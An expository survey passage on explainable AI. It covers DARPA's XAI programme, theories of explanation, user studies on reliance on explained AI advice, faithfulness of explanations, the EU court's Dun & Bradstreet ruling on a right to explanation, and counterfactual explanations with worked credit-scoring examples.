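DARPA assumed that the most accurate techniques tend to be the hardest to explain. Rudin disputes this for data such as credit files. DARPA expected three kinds of solution: neural networks modified to learn explainable features, models with a more readable structure, and post hoc methods like LIME. Eleven teams worked on these. Charles River Analytics, a contractor, built CAMEL, which tests how including or removing concepts a person would recognise affects a model, then turns the resulting causal account into a narrative. For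 example, CAMEL might explain why an agent in a game attacked by stating that the agent would have retreated if a particular enemy's health had been 50% higher.

A team at Rutgers University explained a model's classifications by showing people examples, selected using a theory of which ones would best teach a person how the model decides. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 presentation by Turek, the programme's second manager, describes a test on scans for a collapsed lung. Radiologists who saw the examples could predict the algorithm's answers better than they could predict the condition, so they had learned something about the model, which is different from making a better diagnosis.

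### The psychology team's model

A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied explanation itself. Its literature review for the programme, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), covers psychological theories, the history of explanation in AI and methods of testing systems with people. The bibliography takes up about 60 pages.

The team's model of explanation, as Gunning and Aha present it, begins when a user receives a recommendation together with an explanation. The explanation changes the user's mental model, meaning their picture of how the system works. A better mental model should help the user perform the task, and should gradually replace their initial trust or mistrust with trust that fits the system's abilities. Researchers can take measurements along the way:

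- They can check the explanation against criteria for a good one.
- They can ask whether the user is satisfied with it.
- They can test the mental model by asking the user to predict what the system will do in new situations.
- They can measure how well the user performs the task.
- They can see whether the user knows when to rely on the system and when not to.

Because satisfaction and understanding have separate tests, a study can detect an explanation that people like but learn nothing from. None of the measures assesses faithfulness directly. The prediction test, which measures simulatability, comes closest, because an explanation that misdescribes the model will often lead to wrong predictions. But a user can predict correctly for the wrong reasons, as Rudin's COMPAS example suggests.

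The programme planned four experimental conditions. Some participants would use the explainable system without explanations, some with full explanations, and some with partial ones, so that researchers could tell which parts helped. A control group would use a standard system that could not produce explanations. Comparing the explainable system with and without explanations separates their effect from any difference in quality between the underlying models.

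### What the programme's leaders concluded

Two parts of the original plan changed. DARPA had wanted the psychology team to turn theories of explanation into a computational model, but Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) report in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* that this proved too ambitious and that the team produced descriptive models instead. DARPA had also planned to test the systems on common problems, but decided that a wider range of problems would be more valuable. The Naval Research Laboratory, which ran the evaluation, developed a system for scoring the design of each team's user study. The scores could show whether a study was sound, but without common problems there was no straightforward way to rank the techniques.

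About 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies, about 10,800 of them unsupervised, for example through an online marketplace for small tasks. Turek reports that users prefer a decision with an explanation to a decision alone. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. He also reports that explanations are more helpful when the AI is wrong, but Jabbour and colleagues' later experiment with clinicians and a biased model gives little support to this finding.

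The retrospective reports some evidence against the assumed trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Turek's example is a technique from the University of California, Berkeley. It compares the evidence behind an image classification with the evidence the network used in training, and can then correct the classification. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. This shows that explanation methods can help engineers improve a model, but not that a more readable model would be equally accurate.

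Gunning and colleagues concluded that no single kind of explanation suits everyone. A doctor would explain a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a medical review board, and they thought a system that could make such adjustments automatically was well beyond the technology of 2021. They regarded user studies as the gold standard for assessing explanations, and wanted measures that developers could apply easily. They were intrigued by a Berkeley study in which users trusted a self-driving system more if they could give it advice as well as receive explanations. Giving advice provides users with a way to correct an error, which a one-way explanation does not.

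### How people explain things to each other

Early AI systems reasoned in explicit logical steps and could print those steps as an explanation. Gunning and Aha note that users still found these explanations insufficient. The computer scientist Tim Miller offered reasons in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He found that everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social.

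Suppose a bank uses a simple scorecard with a pass mark of 620. It refuses an applicant and approves her brother.

| Item | Applicant | Brother |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 700 | 700 |
| High debt ratio | −40 | −40 |
| Late payments | −35 | −35 |
| Short credit history | −25 | 0 |
| Recent credit inquiries | −10 | 0 |
| Score | 590 | 625 |

The table is a complete and faithful explanation of both decisions. A loan officer talking to the applicant would probably not read it out.

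A contrastive explanation gives the reason one thing happened rather than another. If the applicant asks why the bank refused her and approved her brother, the officer should mention her short history and recent inquiries. Debt and late payments lowered her score more than these did, but they lowered his by the same amount, so they don't explain the difference. If she asks instead why the bank approved her two years ago but not now, the answer may be her new debts. CAMEL's reply about the game is also contrastive, because it explains the attack by stating when the agent would have retreated.

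People also select one or two causes from a long list, and tend to favour causes that are unusual or under someone's control. A loan officer, for example, might say only, "Your debts are too high for your income."

Explanations are social in that the speaker adapts them to what the listener already knows and wants. If the applicant says she knows about her late payments, the officer might reply, "Apart from the late payments, the main problem is your debt, including the car loan you co-signed."

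Miller also found that people find statistical generalisations less satisfying than causes. The applicant, for example, would learn little from hearing how many people with her score default.

### The question bank

Designers still need to know which questions people will ask. Liao, Gruen and Miller interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists who worked on AI products, and compiled a bank of questions that users ask about such systems in *Questioning the AI* (2020). The table applies some of the question bank's categories to the scorecard and lists a method that could answer each question.

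| Kind of question | What the applicant might ask | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Why | Why is my score 590? | Feature attribution |
| Why not | Why didn't I pass, when my brother did? | Comparison with an approved case |
| What if | What would my score be without the late payments? | Running the model on a changed file |
| How to change it | What would get me approved? | Counterfactual explanation |
| How to keep it | How much worse could my brother's record get before he failed? | A rule giving the conditions under which the result stays the same |
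| How, in general | How does the bank score everyone? | The scorecard itself, or a simple approximation of a complex model |
| Performance | How often is the score wrong about people like me? | Test results for similar applicants |
| Data | Whose records did the bank use to build this? | Description of the training data |

With the scorecard, the bank can answer the "what if" question with one subtraction, which shows that without the late payments she would have 625 points and pass. With a neural network, the bank would have to run the model again without them, because SHAP values do not reliably predict the effect of changing an input. A bank whose only explanation tool is SHAP will be tempted to answer every question in the table with the same chart.

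The last two rows concern the system's record and origins, which an analysis of a single decision cannot reveal. One weakness of the question bank is that it draws on interviews with product designers, who may not know everything users want to ask.

### The organisation around the model

Ehsan and Riedl argued in *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) that designers should begin by asking who the user is, what they value and how they relate to other people. What a loan officer does with a score, for example, depends on her managers, colleagues and customers as well as on the model.

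Ehsan, Riedl and three other researchers developed this idea in *Expanding Explainability* (2021). They interviewed 29 AI users and practitioners about an imagined sales tool that recommends a price. Besides the model's reasons, the tool shows what colleagues did with earlier recommendations, when they did it and why. The researchers call this social transparency.

At the bank, the officer might see that three colleagues had overridden low scores for seasonal workers because the model misjudged irregular income. That would help her more than another chart showing the same error, and an explanation of the model alone couldn't include it because the information isn't in the model. But if her colleagues had overridden the scores out of favouritism, their notes could mislead her by making it look like expertise. The interviewees also raised concerns about bias, privacy and information overload.

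### What selection leaves out

Miller's findings pose a problem for faithfulness. The scorecard used four deductions, so an officer who mentions only debt leaves out the other three causes of the score.

One reply is that omission is harmless as long as what remains is true. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that every explanation short enough to read leaves something out. If the applicant hears about her debt and pays off enough to remove that deduction, her score rises to 630 and she passes without needing to know about the inquiries.

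But a true statement can also mislead by leaving out other reasons. Suppose the officer mentions only the short credit history. It did lower the applicant's score by 25 points, so the statement is true. She waits until her history is long enough and applies again with a score of 615, and the bank refuses her again. Listeners normally assume that a speaker has given them the important information, so an officer who cites one reason implies that it was enough to decide the matter.

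An explanation selected for one listener can omit what another needs. Suppose the ten-point deduction had been for the applicant's postcode instead of inquiries. An officer choosing the most useful advice would leave it out, because it is the smallest deduction and moving house is hard, but a regulator looking for discrimination would want to see it first.

Leaving out causes therefore seems acceptable when the selected ones support the conclusion the listener will draw from them, and anyone entitled to check the full list can still do so. The Berkeley team's design for DARPA was compatible with this. As Gunning and Aha describe it, the system generates "reflexive" explanations without considering the user, and selects "rational" ones using a model of the user's beliefs. If the reflexive explanations are accurate, the rational ones can be incomplete without being false, though they can still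 mislead, as the short credit history did.

### Explanation as conversation

Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, argue that researchers still mostly study explanations as fixed objects, even though many people now use AI systems through conversation. In one scenario, Margaret, aged 72, uses a health app that advises her to discuss something with her doctor. She asks what she said that caused concern. The app replies that she reported fatigue on five of the last seven days, that her blood pressure averaged 142/91, and that she took her medication only 61% of the time. The figures are accurate, but they confuse her, and she says nothing at her next appointment. Mathur and Desai suggest giving her the information over several turns and inviting questions.

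Conversation could also make it easier to select which reasons to give. An applicant who learns that her debt counted against her can ask whether anything else did, and the system can answer from the scorecard. This works only if the follow-up answers come from the model that made the decision.

Another scenario has no such safeguard. David tells a travel assistant that he has a small budget, likes the outdoors and is travelling with a child. The assistant recommends a destination, and when he asks why, it cites the child and the outdoor activities. Those details may have shaped the recommendation, or the assistant may have used them to construct a reason afterwards. David can't tell which, and a fluent answer that refers to his own words may make him trust the recommendation too much. The paper calls for research and uses composite stories as illustrations, so it doesn't establish how often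 either problem occurs.

### Generated narratives and the 2026 dilemma

In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) tested generated explanations of why an online product review looked fake or genuine. They first interviewed ten people about how they spot fake reviews. The interviewees looked for personal detail, a coherent story, believable emotion and signs of the writer's motives. The researchers put these cues into instructions for ChatGPT, which classified each review and wrote a short explanation in everyday language.

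They then showed 166 online shoppers six reviews, each with ChatGPT's narrative beside an older kind of explanation that highlighted words. Participants rated their preference from −2 (strongly for highlighting) to +2 (strongly for the narrative). The averages were 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust and 1.04 for persuasiveness. These are large differences, but the satisfaction and understandability scores correlated at about 0.99, so participants may have been expressing one general preference several times.

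The preference is not evidence about faithfulness, because the highlighted words came from a separate classifier and ChatGPT was instructed to mirror the interviewees' reasoning, not to reproduce a classifier's logic. Yet one of the three statements used to score understandability was that the explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent. ChatGPT also classified all six reviews correctly, so participants never saw a persuasive narrative for one of its mistakes. Their higher trust could therefore be well placed in this study but dangerous elsewhere.

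Naveed and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test faithfulness. They describe a wider dilemma in which word highlighting may be formally faithful to a model but make no sense to users, while a narrative may make good sense to users but have an uncertain connection to the model. They hold that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for helping people make sense of a decision, and that explanations are always incomplete but can be adequate for a purpose.

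Whether they are right depends on which question the user is asking. A shopper who wants to judge a review for herself may benefit from a list of suspicious features even if no classifier used them. If a website removes someone's honest review, that person wants to know what the classifier responded to, and an unfaithful narrative gives them the wrong answer. Naveed and colleagues recognise both needs and propose judging an explanation by its model-fit (whether it makes the system's decision procedure intelligible and checkable) and its world-fit (whether it ties the decision to evidence that people can assess).

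They call the dilemma a double bind, which seems too strong, because "Your debts are too high" is both intelligible to the applicant and true of the scorecard. The conflict is sharpest when the model relies on features with no everyday meaning, such as statistical patterns in word choice. CAMEL's experiments with recognisable concepts were one attempt to address this problem.

Their proposal can be applied to the reviews. If the reason given in a narrative for a "fake" verdict is that the review lacks personal experience, researchers could add a believable personal detail and see whether the classifier's verdict changes. They could also show shoppers some wrong verdicts with equally fluent narratives and count how many object.

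## Experiments on people who decide with explained advice

In many experiments, researchers give people advice from an AI system, some of it wrong, and show explanations to only some of them. They then count how often each group follows the advice. Explanations tend to make people more likely to accept the advice, often even when it is wrong, so people who see explanations may decide no better than people who see only the system's answer.

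### Three levels of evaluation

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) summarises the three levels into which Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted tests of explanations. In an application-grounded test, experts do their real work with the system, as when loan officers use explained scores to decide on applications. In a human-grounded test, lay people do a simplified version of the task. A functionally grounded test uses a computed measure, such as infidelity or comprehensiveness, instead of people.

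Each of the cheaper tests is a proxy that relies on an assumption. A bank that tests its charts on people recruited online assumes that they will react as its loan officers would. A bank that only calculates infidelity assumes that charts with better scores lead to better decisions. Either assumption may be true, but checking it requires the more expensive test.

Buçinca and colleagues use "proxy task" slightly differently, to mean a test of whether people can predict the model's output (simulatability). Experts can take these tests as well as lay people. But an officer who can predict every score the bank's model will give may still not know which scores are wrong.

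### Appropriate reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. A bank officer, for example, may have to use a model they distrust. Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. People rely on a system appropriately when they can tell whether its advice is correct and accept or reject it accordingly.

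Accuracy alone does not measure this. Suppose an officer must approve or refuse 100 applications, and the model's advice is correct on 75 of them. Because she has only two options, she decides correctly whenever she accepts correct advice or rejects wrong advice.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 60 of 75 | 69 of 75 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 15 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
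| Correct decisions | 70 | 74 |

Explanations raise her accuracy by four points, but she catches only five of the model's errors instead of ten. Her accuracy rises because she follows a mostly correct model more often, and she would have got 75 right by accepting all of its advice. If a study measured only her accuracy, the explanations would look like a success.

Raees and Papangelis found 22 experiments published since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Most asked participants to decide in stages, so that researchers could see whether the advice changed their decisions. Interventions meant to improve reliance, including explanations, helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so the experiments as a group provide little evidence about people doing their own jobs.

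### Beer reviews, book reviews and law-school questions

Several early studies reported that explanations helped people decide. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in nearly all of these studies, the AI alone would have done better than people with its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the AI's help 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%.

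Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations could help a person and an AI do better together than either would alone, a result they call complementary performance. This is most likely when each can catch some of the other's mistakes, so they chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people.

The study recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. In two of them, participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative. The AI was right on 84% of each set. In the third, participants answered 20 multiple-choice logic questions from a preparation book for the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), the entrance exam for American law schools, and the AI was right on 65%. Participants earned money for each correct answer. On the reviews, they also earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not do by copying the AI.

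Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's answer and its percentage confidence in that answer, and the remaining groups also saw an explanation. Each group had about 100 people. For the reviews, LIME highlighted either the words that supported the AI's answer or the words for and against it. One group saw phrases that a researcher had picked by hand. Bansal and colleagues found no automatic method that gave reasonable explanations for LSAT answers, so one of them wrote arguments of up to two sentences, including arguments for wrong answers.

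On the beer reviews, people alone averaged 82%, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence averaged 89%. Those who also saw LIME's highlights for the chosen answer averaged 88%. On all three tasks, people with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone, but no kind of explanation significantly improved on showing just the AI's answer and confidence.

On beer reviews and LSAT questions, people who saw the case for the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out, which kept the averages similar. But on book reviews, the same kind of explanation raised accuracy by 5% on the cases that the AI got wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants who noticed them learned to rely on the AI less.

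The AI's confidence was also hard to improve on as a guide to its errors. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI was wrong on seven of the 25 where its confidence was lowest and on one of the other 25. A participant who read more carefully whenever confidence fell below about 89% would have given extra attention to seven of the eight errors. An explanation could add to this only by helping participants tell which low-confidence answers were wrong or notice the one high-confidence error.

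Bansal and colleagues tested adaptive explanations, which supported only the AI's answer when its confidence was high but gave arguments for two answers when it was low. People agreed less often with the AI's low-confidence answers, but their accuracy did not significantly improve, because they still had to solve those cases themselves. Even so, on the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw adaptive explanations written by a researcher rated the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

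The participants saw the AI's answer before they had thought about the case, which may have anchored their judgement. They were also crowd workers on everyday tasks, so the results may not carry over to experts. But expertise does not reliably stop people from relying too much on AI. Bansal and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which explanations misled data scientists into trusting models too much when judging whether the models were ready for use. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, heat maps did little to protect clinicians working in their own field from a biased model.

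### Preferring an explanation and predicting a model

Researchers often ask people which explanation they prefer, or have them predict the model's output, because both are easier than measuring decisions. Buçinca and colleagues tested whether these easier measures give the same results as measuring decisions. They showed people 24 photographs of meals, with a simulated AI that classified each meal by whether fat made up more than a set percentage of its nutrients and was wrong a quarter of the time. The explanations either showed four meals that the AI had classed as similar or listed the ingredients it had recognised.

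In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. They were equally accurate with both kinds of explanation, but 62% preferred the examples, which they also trusted more. In the second experiment, 102 people made their own judgments about the meals, and 65 of these people received explained advice. Of those 65, 63% preferred the ingredient lists, and trust was also higher for the lists. But when the AI was wrong, participants were right 63% of the time with examples and only 48% with lists. A designer relying on the first experiment would have chosen examples, while one relying on preferences in the second would have chosen lists, even though people missed more errors with them.

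Buçinca and colleagues think the results differed because people have to study the explanation to do the prediction task. Someone making a decision can skip it, and people tend to avoid mental effort. When 11 other people did the decision task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the examples, as people had in the prediction task. This supports the idea, but the group was small and consisted mostly of graduate students.

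Explanations improved decisions in this study. Participants were right 74% of the time with explained advice and 68% with advice alone. This seems to conflict with Bansal and colleagues' results, but only 19 people received advice alone, and they saw no confidence figure. Even with explanations, participants were slightly less accurate than the AI, which was right 75% of the time.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 participants in all, that test simulatability more directly. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear regression that used either two or eight features. Some saw the weight on each feature, and others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the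 researchers presented the model.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output, but they did not follow its good predictions more closely than other participants did. Their better understanding of the model therefore did not lead to better decisions. Following the model more closely would have helped, because participants' own estimates were less accurate than the model's.

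The first experiment ended with two unusual apartments that had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected these prices less than people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted participants from the odd floor plans. In a later experiment, participants made their own estimate before seeing the model's, and those who saw the weights corrected the errors better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In another, a note pointed out that the apartments were unusual, and participants who saw the weights corrected the prices almost as well as those who did not.

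This result suggests that an inherently interpretable model does not automatically help its users. The weights fully and faithfully described a simple calculation, and people could follow it well enough to predict the output. To correct the price, however, they had to notice something odd about the apartment. Rudin's argument that a readable model is easier to audit still stands, since an auditor has the time and a reason to look for such cases.

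### What the pooled results show

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that, like Bansal and colleagues, found overall that AI assistance improved people's performance but explanations added no further improvement over predictions alone. The paper also cites a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever was better alone. Big Medium's blog post *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, which appears to discuss the same review, reports that neither explanations nor confidence scores had a significant effect on joint performance.

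An average near zero could come from combining explanations that help people catch errors with others that merely persuade them, so researchers have tried to find out how the two kinds differ.

### Explanations that people can check

One proposed answer is verifiability: an explanation helps when it lets someone check the advice with less effort than working out the answer themselves. A loan officer can compare "four late payments since March" with the applicant's file in a few seconds. She has no similar way to check a chart that gives late payments an attribution of −0.12, so she must either believe it or ignore it.

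Mishra and colleagues cite research in which people's ability to verify a claim on their own predicted their reliance better than explanations did. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking easy. This result qualifies the meta-analysis but is consistent with it, because many of the explanations in other experiments were hard to check.

The account also helps explain several earlier results. In one of Buçinca and colleagues' photographs, the simulated AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. The example-based explanation showed pictures of other meals, so a participant could spot the mistake by looking. Judging whether an argument for an LSAT answer is sound, however, takes much the same reasoning as answering the question. Only 2% of the LSAT participants whose comments Bansal and colleagues analysed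 said they used the explanations to check the AI.

People also need a reason to check the AI's advice, such as having reached a different answer themselves. Buçinca and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which people decided most accurately when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. According to Mishra and colleagues, such methods reduce overreliance but require more effort, which may be hard to justify if an officer has hundreds of routine applications to process.

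In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) used this order in two trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems built on language models. In one part of the game, each team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then made a final choice. Over 1,440 of these decisions, teams with AI did better than either people or AI alone. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often. This is consistent with the verifiability account, since players can easily compare a cited clue with the question.

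But players also trusted explanations that contained quotations or superficially resembled the question, although coherent reasoning and a proper understanding of the question were better signs that an answer was correct. When players and an AI disagreed, using the AI's stated confidence to choose between their answers worked about as well as guessing. The confidence scores in Bansal and colleagues' study, which had been adjusted to match the AI's actual error rates, were more useful.

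The players' main fault was underreliance. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from a correct suggestion and gave in to a misleading one 1.7% of the time. Experts who have already committed to an answer may need more help accepting good advice than resisting bad advice.

### Explanations and sources from language models

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how these reasons affect people. The 308 participants each had help from a fictional system called Theta in answering eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta's answers were right half the time and came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both.

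| What came with the answer | Agreed with a correct answer | Agreed with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants often agreed with wrong answers even without an explanation because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both correct and wrong answers, while sources increased agreement with correct answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires. When participants had sources but no explanation, they clicked a source in only about 28% of cases, so much of the benefit probably came from a minority who checked. Forty-five participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when the sources contradicted it.

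When the answer was wrong, adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement again, from 68.2% to 76.9%, perhaps because a convincing explanation made checking seem less necessary. When wrong answers came with explanations but no sources, participants' accuracy fell from 21.8% to 17.2%, while their confidence rose from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65.3% to 27.6%.

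Kim and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people prefer longer and more detailed explanations. Developers often train language models on people's preferences between answers, which would make the models more likely to produce such explanations whether or not they help anyone find a mistake.

Some explanations did help people notice errors. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation was inconsistent than when it was consistent or absent. Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random, so differences between the questions may account for part of this result. Still, readers can check for a contradiction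 without consulting another source, and editing it out would remove a useful warning.

Showing people more of a system's working does not always warn them that its advice may be unreliable. Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs and specifications. Some participants also saw what the AI concluded from each source separately. When the two conclusions agreed, these participants followed the combined advice more often than the others did. When the conclusions disagreed, seeing the disagreement did not change how often people followed the advice.

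The researchers had arranged for the AI to be right 75% of the time in both situations, so agreement was no evidence that its advice was correct. The participants' inference was understandable, since two agreeing assessments are often better evidence than one in ordinary life, but it was wrong for this system, and they couldn't have learned that from the screen. Written explanations raised accuracy in the same experiment by making people follow the AI more in general. As with the loan officer, this helps when the AI is right 75% of the time.

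### Whether the explanations were faithful

Few of these experiments measured whether an explanation matched what the model had computed, and in several the explanations did not come from a model's computation. Buçinca and colleagues simulated their AI. Bansal and colleagues' LSAT arguments came from a person who had no part in the model's predictions. For the reviews, Bansal and colleagues chose LIME and the model it explained partly because human judges had ranked that combination highest, a ranking that measures plausibility.

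Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong, and attached its argument to Theta's answer. They say they assume nothing about whether such explanations describe how a model reached its answer. Their experiment is good evidence about how people respond to reasons, but it cannot show whether people would have caught more errors if they had seen the reasons the model actually used.

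The faithfulness of an explanation can greatly affect trust when the truth would alarm people. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times as much with misleading explanations as with truthful ones that revealed the bias. But recognising a suspect feature is not enough to identify which decisions are wrong. In the University of Texas news article *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override an AI's recommendation when the explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted features relevant to the task, but the extra overrides were no more accurate.

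Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, are unusual in measuring both faithfulness and people's decisions. They compared eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in how they fill in missing features. For one measure of faithfulness, they removed features in order of attributed importance and recorded how quickly the model became uncertain. They also had 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, review cases with a model's score and a chart of one of the eight versions, or with no explanation. The study covered five datasets, including real financial transactions, and produced 3,735 reviews.

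None of the versions made the reviewers more accurate, but explanations consistently made them more confident. The usual calculated measures, including faithfulness and how few features a chart emphasised, poorly predicted whether reviewers found a chart clear or useful. At least for this family of methods, evaluation without human participants, one of Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels, therefore failed to predict the results of a test with people.

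Five of the seven researchers work at Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection systems, so they had no obvious commercial reason to want this result. With 37 participants and eight versions to compare, they could have missed a small gain in accuracy. The rise in confidence is still a concern, because an analyst who feels surer of a decision has less reason to recheck the transaction.

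## A refused phone contract and the legal right to an explanation

People rejected by an automated system rarely see the screen that a loan officer sees. How much they learn about the decision depends largely on what the law requires the company to tell them. An important ruling on this is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which began with a refused mobile phone contract costing €10 a month.

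### The refusal and the questions from Vienna

An Austrian phone operator refused a contract to a woman, referred to as CK in the judgment, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) found her insufficiently creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". This phrase comes from Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. D&B went to court, arguing that it did not have to disclose further information because of a trade secret.

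D&B had told CK a score and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that this did not let her understand how the score was produced. D&B disclosed nothing more, but the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, concluded that the company had done enough. CK challenged the council's conclusion before Vienna's Administrative Court.

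That court asked an expert what D&B would have to disclose. The expert's list included the personal data behind each factor (such as date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. D&B would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

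The information D&B had given CK, including her score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the profile behind the refusal had rated her unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court therefore asked the Court of Justice how much CK was entitled to know, and whether she had to receive enough to contest the decision and confirm that the explanation was true. It also asked what should happen if the information she was owed contained trade secrets or other people's data.

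### Intelligible and accurate at once

The GDPR refers to an explanation in recital 71, which is part of the preamble, but none of its articles explicitly mentions a right to one. Article 22 restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing and generally lets people contest those it allows. The Court of Justice reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it, and concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result.

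The Court held that D&B must therefore explain, in a concise and intelligible form, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data to obtain the actual result. The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful as well as understandable. D&B's statement about equal weighting was easy to read, but it did not explain the refusal unless it described the calculation behind it.

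The Court held that D&B could not meet its duty by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A company must explain its calculation even when it is complicated. The Court thus supported only part of the expert's list. CK must be able to understand which of her data D&B used and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how D&B used them.

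The Court did not say how to measure whether an explanation is faithful, and it did not adopt the expert's plan for CK to check the explanation herself against other people's scores. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access wherever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court ruled that the GDPR does not permit such a general exclusion.

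This procedure could ease the conflict between a complete explanation and a readable one. An authority could examine D&B's formula in confidence and confirm that a short explanation matches it, while CK receives only the short version. The authority would need staff who can make that comparison, which is easy for a scorecard and much harder for a neural network. The Court of Justice interpreted the law and left the dispute for the court in Vienna to decide.

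### Counterfactual explanations

The Court did suggest that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how much her data would have had to differ for the result to change. This is a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed for automated decisions under the GDPR in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*.

Their method searches for an altered file x′ that is as close as possible to the real file x but receives the desired output y′. In symbols, it looks for

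arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is the penalty for missing the desired output, weighted by λ, and d is the distance between the altered file and the real one. An analyst starts with a small λ and raises it until the output is close enough to the desired one.

Suppose a lender calculates

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt

with both amounts in units of €10,000, and approves anyone who scores at least 4. An applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 1 scores 3, so the lender refuses her. If d simply adds up the changes in income and debt, the search will reduce her debt, because a unit of debt moves the score by 3 and a unit of income by only 2. With λ at 1 it stops at a score of 3.83, where a further cut in debt would add more distance than it removed in penalty. With λ at 10 it reaches 3.98, and as λ rises the debt approaches two-thirds, or about 0.67.

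There are two simple ways to explain the refusal:

- With an income of 3.5 (€35,000) and the same debt, she would have passed.
- With a debt of about 0.67 (€6,667) and the same income, she would have passed.

Both statements are true of the model, and anyone who can run it can confirm them. The letter should round the debt down, since a debt of €6,700 gives a score of 3.99, which means another refusal. Many combinations would also work, such as an income of 3.2 with a debt of 0.8.

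If the lender gives only one statement, the choice of distance can determine which one the applicant gets. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies among people. If incomes typically differ from the median by €20,000 and debts by €10,000, the income change counts as 0.25 and the debt change as 0.33. The nearest approved file is now the one with the higher income, although the model and the applicant are the same. Feature attributions similarly depend on their baseline, but this statement at least has a definite meaning.

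### Which counterfactual to give

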